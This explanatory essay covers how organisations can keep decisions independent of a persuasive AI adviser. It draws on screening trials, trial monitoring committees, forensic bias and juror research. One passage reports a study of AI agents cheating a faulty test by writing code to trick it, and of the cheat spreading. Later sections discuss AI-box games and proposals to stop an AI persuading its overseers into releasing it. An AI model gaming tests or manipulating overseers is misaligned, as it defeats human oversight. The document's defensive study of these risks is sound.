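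Researchers have tried using AI as an additional or replacement reader of mammograms. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any scan that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the researchers judged the combination no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other trials.

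The largest randomized trial, MASAI, used AI differently, to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and to help them detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer that screening missed and that was found before the next screening, compared with 1.76 under ordinary double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a much higher rate in the AI group. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

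MASAI shows that a check can work well without being independent of the AI, if the AI is accurate and researchers can compare its record with what happened to patients. The chlorine adviser has no such record on large dose cuts. The adviser also gives arguments for its conclusions, whereas the screening software only scores and marks scans.

### The two-person rule

The American military requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the launch order against sealed codes and then turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, the crew of a second launch centre must do the same before a missile will fire.

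The rule protects against a single officer who is malicious, confused or under threat. It does not protect against a bad order, because neither officer's job is to judge whether a launch is wise, and an American president can order one alone. A false order with valid codes would deceive both officers.

The rule also depends on people doing the checks. In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several people at both bases were supposed to check for warheads but did not do so properly. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized the warheads were missing from storage.

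The water company could give two operators a key each and require both keys before the pumps will go below a minimum dose. That would stop an intruder with one stolen password, but not an argument that had convinced both operators.

Article 14(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies a similar idea to AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

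A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the requirement for two checks as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their freedom.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organizations need to check the current version of the Act before relying on either date.

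Two people can separately verify a facial recognition match and still make the same mistake, because both start from the face the software selected. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his old driving-licence photo and a security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the same footage. Investigators could have made a more independent check by finding out where Williams was that day.

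### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest way to keep a reviewer independent of the adviser is to collect the reviewer's answer first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure that does this:

1. A person and an AI judge a case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

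They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person who then decides. They calculated how each method would have done on more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The separate judgements did better on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

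The result looks less favourable for surprising advice. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so by these figures it does better overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time in the datasets. If it were right only 23% of the time, as in the earlier example of a convincing recommendation, the procedure would be about 7 points less accurate than ordinary advice.

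The tiebreak is the weak point. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person, who had no answer of their own to defend, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. This is perhaps because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The water company can avoid the tiebreak by collecting separate judgements and not giving the adviser a vote. If the reviewers' dose differs from the adviser's, the company keeps the old dose until a test settles the question.

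*Judge first, then ask* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which 150 people gave their own answer either before or after seeing an AI's advice. Those who answered first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the advice first did better when it was right. A company that mainly fears a disastrous mistake should have people answer first, but this may be a poor choice for pump repairs.

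A first answer helps only if people don't abandon it too easily. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, work out how much copying a panel can tolerate. In their model, each reviewer forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and then copies it with probability π. Let *d* be the share of reviewers who would choose the right answer unaided, minus the share who would choose the wrong one. A large panel stays reliable even when the AI is wrong if

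(1 − π) × *d* > π

If 70% of reviewers would recognize bad advice unaided and 30% would miss it, *d* is 0.4, and most votes will on average go against the advice as long as reviewers copy the AI less than about 29% of the time. If they copy it half the time, 65% of their votes will support the bad advice. A majority of three would then approve it 72% of the time and a majority of eleven 85% of the time, so adding reviewers makes the error more likely. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option.

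### Writing, dividing the evidence and arguing against

Reviewers can also influence one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched a fourth in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

A group's judgment can become less useful when its members influence one another, even if nobody gives a wrong answer on purpose. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's border. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together but the group did not become more accurate. The company's reviewers should therefore each write down a dose, a level of confidence and their main reason before they meet. This does not remove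 the influence of a source they all share, such as the adviser's document.

Giving reviewers different materials deals with that problem more directly. A microbiologist could receive the raw bacteria counts, an operator the list of proposed doses, and a pipe engineer a map showing where water stands longest. The adviser shouldn't choose what goes into each package, because it could leave the same fact out of all of them.

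The danger is that nobody combines what the reviewers each know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already has and neglect those only one member knows. A 2012 review of 65 studies found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of them. Each reviewer should therefore report what their own package contains before anyone gives an opinion. If the operator knows that one street is always at the end of the old main, and the microbiologist has seen high counts there, both need to say so.

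The company can also assign somebody to argue against the advice, as it does during the waiting period. This ensures that the group hears objections and lets a junior engineer raise them without seeming disloyal. But people can easily discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to make it. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed made others think more broadly than an assigned critic did. The assigned critic sometimes led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

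Someone who already doubts the lower dose would be a better critic than someone assigned to the role. If nobody doubts it, the assigned critic can rely on checkable facts, such as an earlier outbreak at a similar works.

### Other AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap and don't get tired, and the company could send a recommendation to ten of them in a minute. But they often make the same mistakes.

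Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors went together and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 questions in the main dataset, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be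 defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of responses.

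| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| One leading model from each of three companies | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five small models | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the most independent evidence, but the three leading models still gave the best answers on these questions. On a second set, where those models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Independence therefore can't replace competence, since a reviewer who guessed at random would also be fully independent.

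*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar mistakes among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of system may not reduce shared mistakes much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports them between two kinds of AI judge.

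People seem to differ more from AIs than AIs do from one another. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people often knew the right diagnosis when AI failed, and that groups containing several of each did best. A company with three AI reviewers would probably gain more from adding an experienced operator than a fourth AI.

An AI reviewer may also be open to persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for their view on disputed claims, presented arguments for the other side, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, ended up with the opposite view in 63–69% of trials, but it also did so in 52% of trials without any persuasion. Another model changed its view less often when it heard the arguments than when it didn't. These are small, older models, and the results are better evidence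 that their opinions are unstable than that arguments change them. In either case, it is doubtful that an AI can reliably check a recommendation after reading the adviser's full case for it.

Bad ideas can spread between AI systems even after a reviewer has caught them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents could honestly accept the failure or report the test, or they could cheat by writing code to trick it, which the instructions forbade. In teams that shared a record of their work, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

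Vaid then added an AI reviewer. With a clear rule and code it could inspect, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Later agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", went on to cheat themselves.

Warnings from honest agents helped more, if they came early. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

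Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them involved programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments are a good reason not to let reviewers share a running record, though they don't show that AI reviewers would copy one another's judgements about chlorine. The company can start each AI reviewer afresh, give it the measurements without the adviser's argument or other reviewers' verdicts, and keep rejected proposals out of the files that other systems read.

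AI reviewers are most useful for narrow tasks whose results people can check. One could search the maintenance records for every complaint about standing water, and an engineer could read the complaints it found. Another could recalculate the adviser's chlorine figures from the laboratory's data.

The company can also use old proposals with known results to measure how often its reviewers, human or AI, make the same errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 of the same 100 bad proposals. If their errors were independent, all three would miss about three of the same proposals. If all three miss the same 20, hiring a fourth reviewer with similar training won't help much. The company should look for what those 20 have in common, such as a pipe that appears in nobody's records.

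## Separating those who hear the argument from those who decide

If the reviewers and the operations director all read the adviser's case for less chlorine, they can all go wrong for the same reason. The company can limit the damage by keeping the case from the director and giving the people who read it no control over the pumps.

### The procedure and its form

1. *Appoint hearers.* Two engineers question the adviser for as long as they like. They can't change a dose, sign a contract or edit the pumps' settings, but they can still call the shift engineer, who may restore the old dose.
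2. *Fill in a form.* If the hearers find a serious flaw, they reject the advice. Otherwise they complete five entries on a single page.
3. *Check the entries.* A clerk who has not heard the argument traces every fact to its source.
4. *Decide.* The director reads the form and approves the step, refuses it or asks for another test. The director doesn't read the argument or discuss it with the hearers.
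5. *Keep a record.* The clerk stores the hearers' conversations with the adviser, so that investigators can read them if something goes wrong.

For the first works to try the lower dose, the form might look like this:

| Entry | What the hearers write |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Cut the dose by a third at one works for at least a month of warm weather |
| Predicted measurable result | Every tap keeps at least 0.2 milligrams per litre of free chlorine, and by-products fall by at least 20% |
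| Worst case | Bacteria survive in the old main, and people in one town fall ill before the laboratory has its results |
| Evidence that did not come from the adviser | Our own measurements of the new filters; four weeks of clean samples from the test pipe; nothing from a works that supplies customers at this dose |
| What would show it wrong | Any *E. coli*; free chlorine below 0.2 at any tap for two days; by-products falling by less than 20% |

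The evidence entry needs the most care. A figure counts only if somebody measured it or looked it up without the adviser's help. The adviser's summary of the company's own records doesn't count, because the adviser chose what to include. If nothing qualifies, the hearers may write "none", which is useful for the director to know.

The form has no space for the adviser's reasoning or the hearers' confidence. The director already knows that two engineers found no serious flaw, because otherwise they would have rejected the advice. In the earlier example, that fact raises a surprising recommendation's chance of being right from 20% to 23%. Hearing the argument in person would mostly give the director the same weak evidence, presented more persuasively.

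Now suppose hearers can find solid outside evidence for 60% of right recommendations and 15% of wrong ones, and that the director approves a trial only when the form includes such evidence.

| Out of 1,000 surprising recommendations | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearers find the case convincing | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| The form also has solid outside evidence | 114 | 96 | 54% |

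These percentages are invented. The improvement comes from requiring outside evidence, which also sends 76 correct recommendations back for more work. A director who had heard the argument could apply the same requirement, but would be more tempted to waive it.

### Committees that see a trial's results

Medicine has used a similar separation since the 1960s. A large drug trial can run for years, and somebody has to check the results along the way, in case the drug is killing people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong. But if the people running the trial saw these results, they might recruit different patients or redefine success. In 1967 advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed giving the job to a formal committee with outside experts, now called a *data monitoring committee*.

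FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes how such a committee usually works:

1. The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, appoints three or more people, mostly doctors and at least one statistician. They should have no financial interest in the result and preferably no strong views on the treatment.
2. A statistician prepares the results for each treatment group.
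3. The committee meets in two sessions. Company staff may attend the open session, which covers combined figures such as how many patients have joined or dropped out. In the closed session, the committee compares the treatment groups.
4. The committee recommends continuing the trial, changing it, pausing it or stopping it. Most often it recommends continuing as planned.
5. In almost all cases, the sponsor makes the decision.

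If the committee recommends no change, its report can be a single sentence. If it recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed for a reasoned decision. A sponsor with a compelling need to know more during the trial should ask written questions, preferably ones that can be answered yes or no. Anyone who learns the answers should take no part in running the trial.

The FDA also explains why a promise of silence isn't enough. Even if a statistician who has seen the results never mentions them in a meeting about changing the trial, they will influence any opinion the statistician gives, and a facial expression may reveal something. For the same reason, a convinced engineer shouldn't sit in on the director's meeting about chlorine.

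An outside statistician offers more protection but may know the trial less well. In *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, Ellenberg (2012) supports using a separate statistician but notes that the practice remains controversial.

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft replacement for the agency's 2006 advice and had not taken effect by July 2026. In the draft, the FDA strongly recommends a data monitoring committee for trials in which participants risk death or serious illness. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that, under the draft, the steering committee that helps run a trial should never see the outcomes for each treatment group.

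A committee's members look at numbers that nobody selected to persuade them, while the people who hear the argument at the company talk to a system that can answer every objection. The company therefore needs extra precautions, such as the fixed form and the clerk's check.

### Two trials under pressure

The separation mattered in May 2020 during RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. One treatment was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that American regulators had already authorized for emergency use. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) gives an account of what happened, written by committee members.

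By 13 May, 1,387 patients had been assigned to hydroxychloroquine and 2,813 to usual care. The death rate was slightly higher in the drug group, but the difference could have been due to chance, so the committee let the trial continue. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a report, based on hospital records from several countries, that linked the drug to 34% higher mortality. The British medicines regulator told the investigators to immediately stop recruiting patients for hydroxychloroquine.

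The investigators couldn't see their results, so they asked the committee to review them urgently. Over a holiday weekend, the regulator asked the committee for the death figures. The committee refused, and after much discussion the regulator let recruitment continue. By 4 June the data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, and the committee advised showing the investigators the results. The investigators closed that part of the trial and announced the findings the next day, the same day the *Lancet* report was retracted.

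Since hydroxychloroquine didn't help, stopping in May wouldn't have deprived anyone of a useful treatment. But doctors would have had to rely on an unsound report and an unfinished trial. Sandercock and colleagues are defending their own decision, though the retraction supports them.

In the same trial, secrecy meant that doctors elsewhere treated very sick patients for 19 days without knowing about a promising result. On 28 May the committee saw that the death rate was 14% lower among patients assigned to dexamethasone, a steroid. However, the drug appeared to harm patients who didn't need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete data before anyone announced a result. The results announced on 16 June showed that dexamethasone had reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen, but not among the rest.

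The LIGHT trial, which tested whether the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion was safe for the heart, went worse. When a quarter of the heart attacks and other events the trial planned to count had occurred, 35 were in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that the sponsor, Orexigen, shared this result widely within the company and with business partners, and claimed a benefit for the heart in a patent application. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Cardiovascular safety of naltrexone-bupropion combination remains uncertain after termination of trial* reports that the filing made the result public in March 2015. The academics leading the trial felt they had to end it.

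By the halfway point, the drug group had had 90 events and the placebo group 102, according to *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities*. Of these, 55 in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group had occurred since the first look. Orexigen's early figure, a 41% reduction in risk, was accurate, but the advantage had mostly disappeared by the halfway point. Because the trial ended early, it couldn't establish whether the drug was safe for the heart.

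### Knowing the case and examining the evidence

Knowing the facts of a case may change what a forensic examiner sees. A suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, but an examiner who knows about it may look harder for similarities.

In 2006 Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognize their old cases, and a colleague told them the prints were a pair the FBI had famously matched by mistake. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide and one still called them a match. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave DNA evidence from a rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who knew that one suspect had accused another, had said the accused man might have contributed to the sample. Only one of the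 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Both studies are small, and the new DNA analysts may have differed from the original ones in more than what they knew about the case.

Thompson (2018), in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, reports a larger experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners from five countries looked at 12 patterns made in a laboratory. They compared the true explanation of each pattern with a plausible false one and had surprising difficulty telling the two apart. Other scientific findings and facts from the investigation influenced their judgements, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. Thompson's summary doesn't include the size of these effects.

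Laboratories can limit this influence in several ways:

- *Case manager.* One person talks to the police, knows the whole case and chooses the tests. The examiner receives only the items and information needed for each test.
- *Sequential unmasking.* The examiner records key judgements before learning anything that might bias them.
- *Blind re-examination.* A second examiner, who doesn't know the potentially biasing facts, repeats the key judgements.

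CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool to help laboratories use an expanded version of sequential unmasking.

The laboratory still has to decide what an examiner needs to know. In 2015 a US national commission on forensic science defined information as *task-relevant* only if it helps an examiner draw conclusions from the physical evidence by an accepted method. A microbiologist testing a water sample from the old main needs to know its temperature and collection time, but not the chlorine dose or what the adviser predicted.

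Some laboratory managers say that withholding context from examiners is impractical. Thompson and colleagues interviewed 56 managers and section heads at 11 agencies and found that some laboratories were successfully using methods that others had dismissed as impossible. In some disciplines, the work went faster because examiners no longer spent time on irrelevant details.

The people at the water company who hear the adviser's argument can act as case managers. They know why the adviser expects clean water, so they can choose a test that would expose a mistake. They send the microbiologist numbered bottles with a neutral question, such as "How many coliforms are in each?" Her results go straight to the clerk, so the case managers can't soften them.

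### Whether people can disregard what they have heard

The separation would be unnecessary if a director could hear the argument and then set it aside. Courts assume jurors can do something similar. When jurors hear *inadmissible evidence*, which the court's rules don't allow them to use, the judge usually tells them to disregard it.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Such an instruction can even backfire. In a 1950s University of Chicago project, mock jurors awarded more money when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when nobody objected to its mention.

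*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) discusses two reasons why jurors may fail to disregard evidence they are told to ignore. Trying to suppress a thought while following a complicated case can bring it to mind more often, and people may resist a judge who limits what they can consider.

Giving people a reason to distrust the evidence seems to work better. In one earlier experiment, mock jurors convicted less often when they learned that a wiretap was unreliable than when they learned that the police had obtained it illegally. In other experiments, jurors who had reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced the evidence gave verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard it. This fits the earlier finding that people dropped a conspiracy theory after learning that an AI had misled them about it. The water company's director would usually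 have no such reason for distrust.

Sandberg and colleagues tested four remedies on 322 people who read about a killing in a bar fight and learned of the defendant's old conviction. The remedies were raising suspicion about the prosecutor's motives, explaining why the conviction was a poor guide, asking jurors to commit in advance to ignoring such evidence, and asking them to advise future jurors. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect. About 48% voted not guilty with no remedy, compared with 60% with all four. But the analysis tested 15 effects, so it had about a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result even if none of the remedies worked.

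A second experiment, with 624 people, was meant to confirm the result. The odds of a conviction were 1.47 times as high with a judge's instruction alone as with the instruction and all four remedies. That difference was barely significant in a test for an effect in only one direction, and the four groups didn't differ significantly overall.

The larger problem is that hearing about the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so the remedies had little influence to undo. People who received all four remedies convicted less often than people who had never heard the evidence, though the difference could be due to chance. The remedies may simply have made jurors more lenient.

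Most of this research concerns volunteers judging invented cases, and a director who knows the subject might be better at disregarding the argument. Still, the company shouldn't rely on asking the director to do so. A director who has heard the argument by accident can pass the decision to a deputy who hasn't.

### Keeping contact with an AI apart from authority

Writers on AI safety have worried for decades that an AI might persuade people to release it from confinement. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, played a confined AI in text conversations with people who had the power to release it. He persuaded the first two to let him out, then lost two of three later games. He never published the conversations. The games are weak evidence about real AI, but they show the risk of letting the person who hears the AI's argument also decide whether to release it.

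Some early proposals would have denied the people who talk to an AI the power to release it, or restricted the AI to short answers. Later ones limited how much any one overseer reads, for example by splitting a long answer among several people. A short passage gives an AI less room to manipulate its reader, but someone who sees only one passage may miss an error in the argument as a whole.

A recent online essay, *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, proposes that AI companies employ "model whisperers", the only people who may talk to a newly trained system. They would have no power to write the company's code, change access permissions or reach the files that contain the model. The essay suggests further limits:

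- The whisperers begin with text alone, send less than one message every four minutes, and take an hour's break after each hour.
- A weaker AI rewords the system's answers, which may remove some of their persuasive force.
- Whisperers work in pairs with very different backgrounds, and one approves each answer before the other reads it.
- The system keeps no long-term memory of them.
- The company checks their psychological health every three months or so and never moves them to another job.

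The proposal assumes that persuasion takes time and that a persuaded person can't persuade a colleague in the same way. If either assumption fails, separation offers much less protection. Nobody has tested the arrangement on people. The essay suggests training a strong AI to steer a weaker one that stands in for a human, but says this might only uncover odd tricks that don't work on people.

### When a hearer becomes an advocate

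A convinced engineer will want the form to succeed. She might truthfully write "bacteria counts stayed within the normal range" when a sceptic would write "bacteria counts doubled but stayed within the normal range".

She may also pass on the adviser's claims without realizing it, as many analysts in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done. Leaving her opinion off the form may not help much, because the bloodstain examiners ignored a colleague's opinion but were influenced by facts. Her choice of facts could therefore do more harm than her enthusiasm.

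The company can therefore split the form between people who have heard the argument and people who haven't. Those who have heard it write the proposed action and the predicted result. A microbiologist and an operator who haven't heard it write the worst case and what would show that the advice is wrong. The clerk sends back any evidence that the first group can't trace to a source other than the adviser.

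Rotating the hearers also helps, because each spends less time with the adviser and a newcomer may notice something that their predecessors had come to accept. But some of the persuasion may last for months after a hearer rotates out, so former hearers can make decisions about other subjects but not about chlorine.

Rotation can also leave the company with no one who hasn't heard the argument. If it has 12 senior engineers and appoints two new hearers each month, all 12 will have heard the argument after six months. The company should keep at least three or four of them from hearing it so that they can serve as future deciders and reviewers. New hearers are easier to mislead on technical points, so the company can replace one member of each pair at a time.

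### When the form leaves out too much

Some correct ideas depend on a long chain of reasoning and have little outside evidence at first. In the 1920s the German scientist Alfred Wegener argued that continents move, citing measurements that seemed to show Greenland drifting away from Europe by many metres a year. The true rate is a few centimetres a year. On a form like the water company's, his prediction would have failed, although he was right that continents move.

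The company therefore needs a way to request more, but it shouldn't simply hand the director the full argument. In the earlier example, 620 convincing recommendations had no solid outside evidence, and only 76 of them were right. A director who read all 620 arguments and approved whatever seemed convincing would be right 12% of the time. The company can offer these options instead:

1. *Ask a factual question.* The director writes to the clerk, who gets an answer from somebody other than the adviser if possible.
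2. *Send the argument to a new expert.* The expert reads everything and proposes a measurement that would show whether the argument is right. The expert then counts as a hearer and has no vote.
3. *Read it and step aside.* The director may read the full argument, but a deputy who hasn't read it then makes the decision.

Hearers can also ask for a new expert if they believe the form can't convey the main point. If the expert finds a cheap, safe test, the company can run it even if only the hearers understand the theory.

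A factual answer is often enough. Later in RECOVERY, the regulator worried about the safety of an antibody treatment and asked for results by treatment group. The committee listed the outcomes it had reviewed and gave the numbers of patients and deaths for both groups combined, and the regulator accepted this.

The clerk should refuse questions whose answers would reveal too much. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a funder that asked for a heart trial's estimated chance of success before agreeing to pay more. The monitoring board refused because the funder could have inferred from the estimate how the treatment was doing. "How sure are the engineers?" is a similar question, because the answer would pass the hearers' confidence to the director without any evidence the director could check.

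### When deciders ask the adviser themselves

A curious director can defeat the arrangement by asking the adviser "Why less chlorine?" on a phone at home. A director who avoids the adviser but asks a general chatbot to explain the form may get the same argument if both products use the same model.

Medical trials show that people may bypass a separation when they have enough reason to. *The BRAIN TRIAL* tested a drug for head injuries. The rules restricted who could see the results, but the firm that packed the drugs also had a copy of the code identifying each patient's treatment. The sponsor obtained the code from that firm and used it to run three analyses before the trial ended.

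The company can block the director's account from asking about chlorine and keep the hearers' conversations in files that the director can't open. It can't control every phone, so the decision form should also include a list of every person and AI system the director consulted. A director who admits to a private conversation passes the decision to a deputy and faces no penalty, because people would hide such conversations if the company punished the admission.

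The company also has to make the official route quick. If the clerk takes three weeks to answer a simple question, even a conscientious director will be tempted to ask the adviser.

### Who answers for the decision

Dividing the work makes it easier for both the hearers and the director to deny responsibility if people fall ill. The hearers can say they decided nothing, and the director can say the form looked fine, so the company's lawyers may have trouble finding anyone who was clearly at fault.

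Clinical trials have only partly solved this problem. The sponsor is responsible for the decision, but committee members may still worry about being sued over their advice. Ellenberg wrote that neither commercial nor government sponsors had dealt with that liability adequately. In the RECOVERY trial, the University of Oxford agreed to cover the unpaid committee members against legal action over their work.

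The water company can name who is responsible for each duty. The hearers answer for the accuracy of their entries and for any serious objection they knew about but left out. The clerk answers for checking the sources. The director answers for the decision, including a decision to go ahead when the evidence entry is "none". The company should protect all of them from liability for honest mistakes, but not for hiding evidence.

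The director must also be free to refuse a form without proving the adviser wrong. Otherwise the director would have to study the argument to answer it, and would become another hearer.
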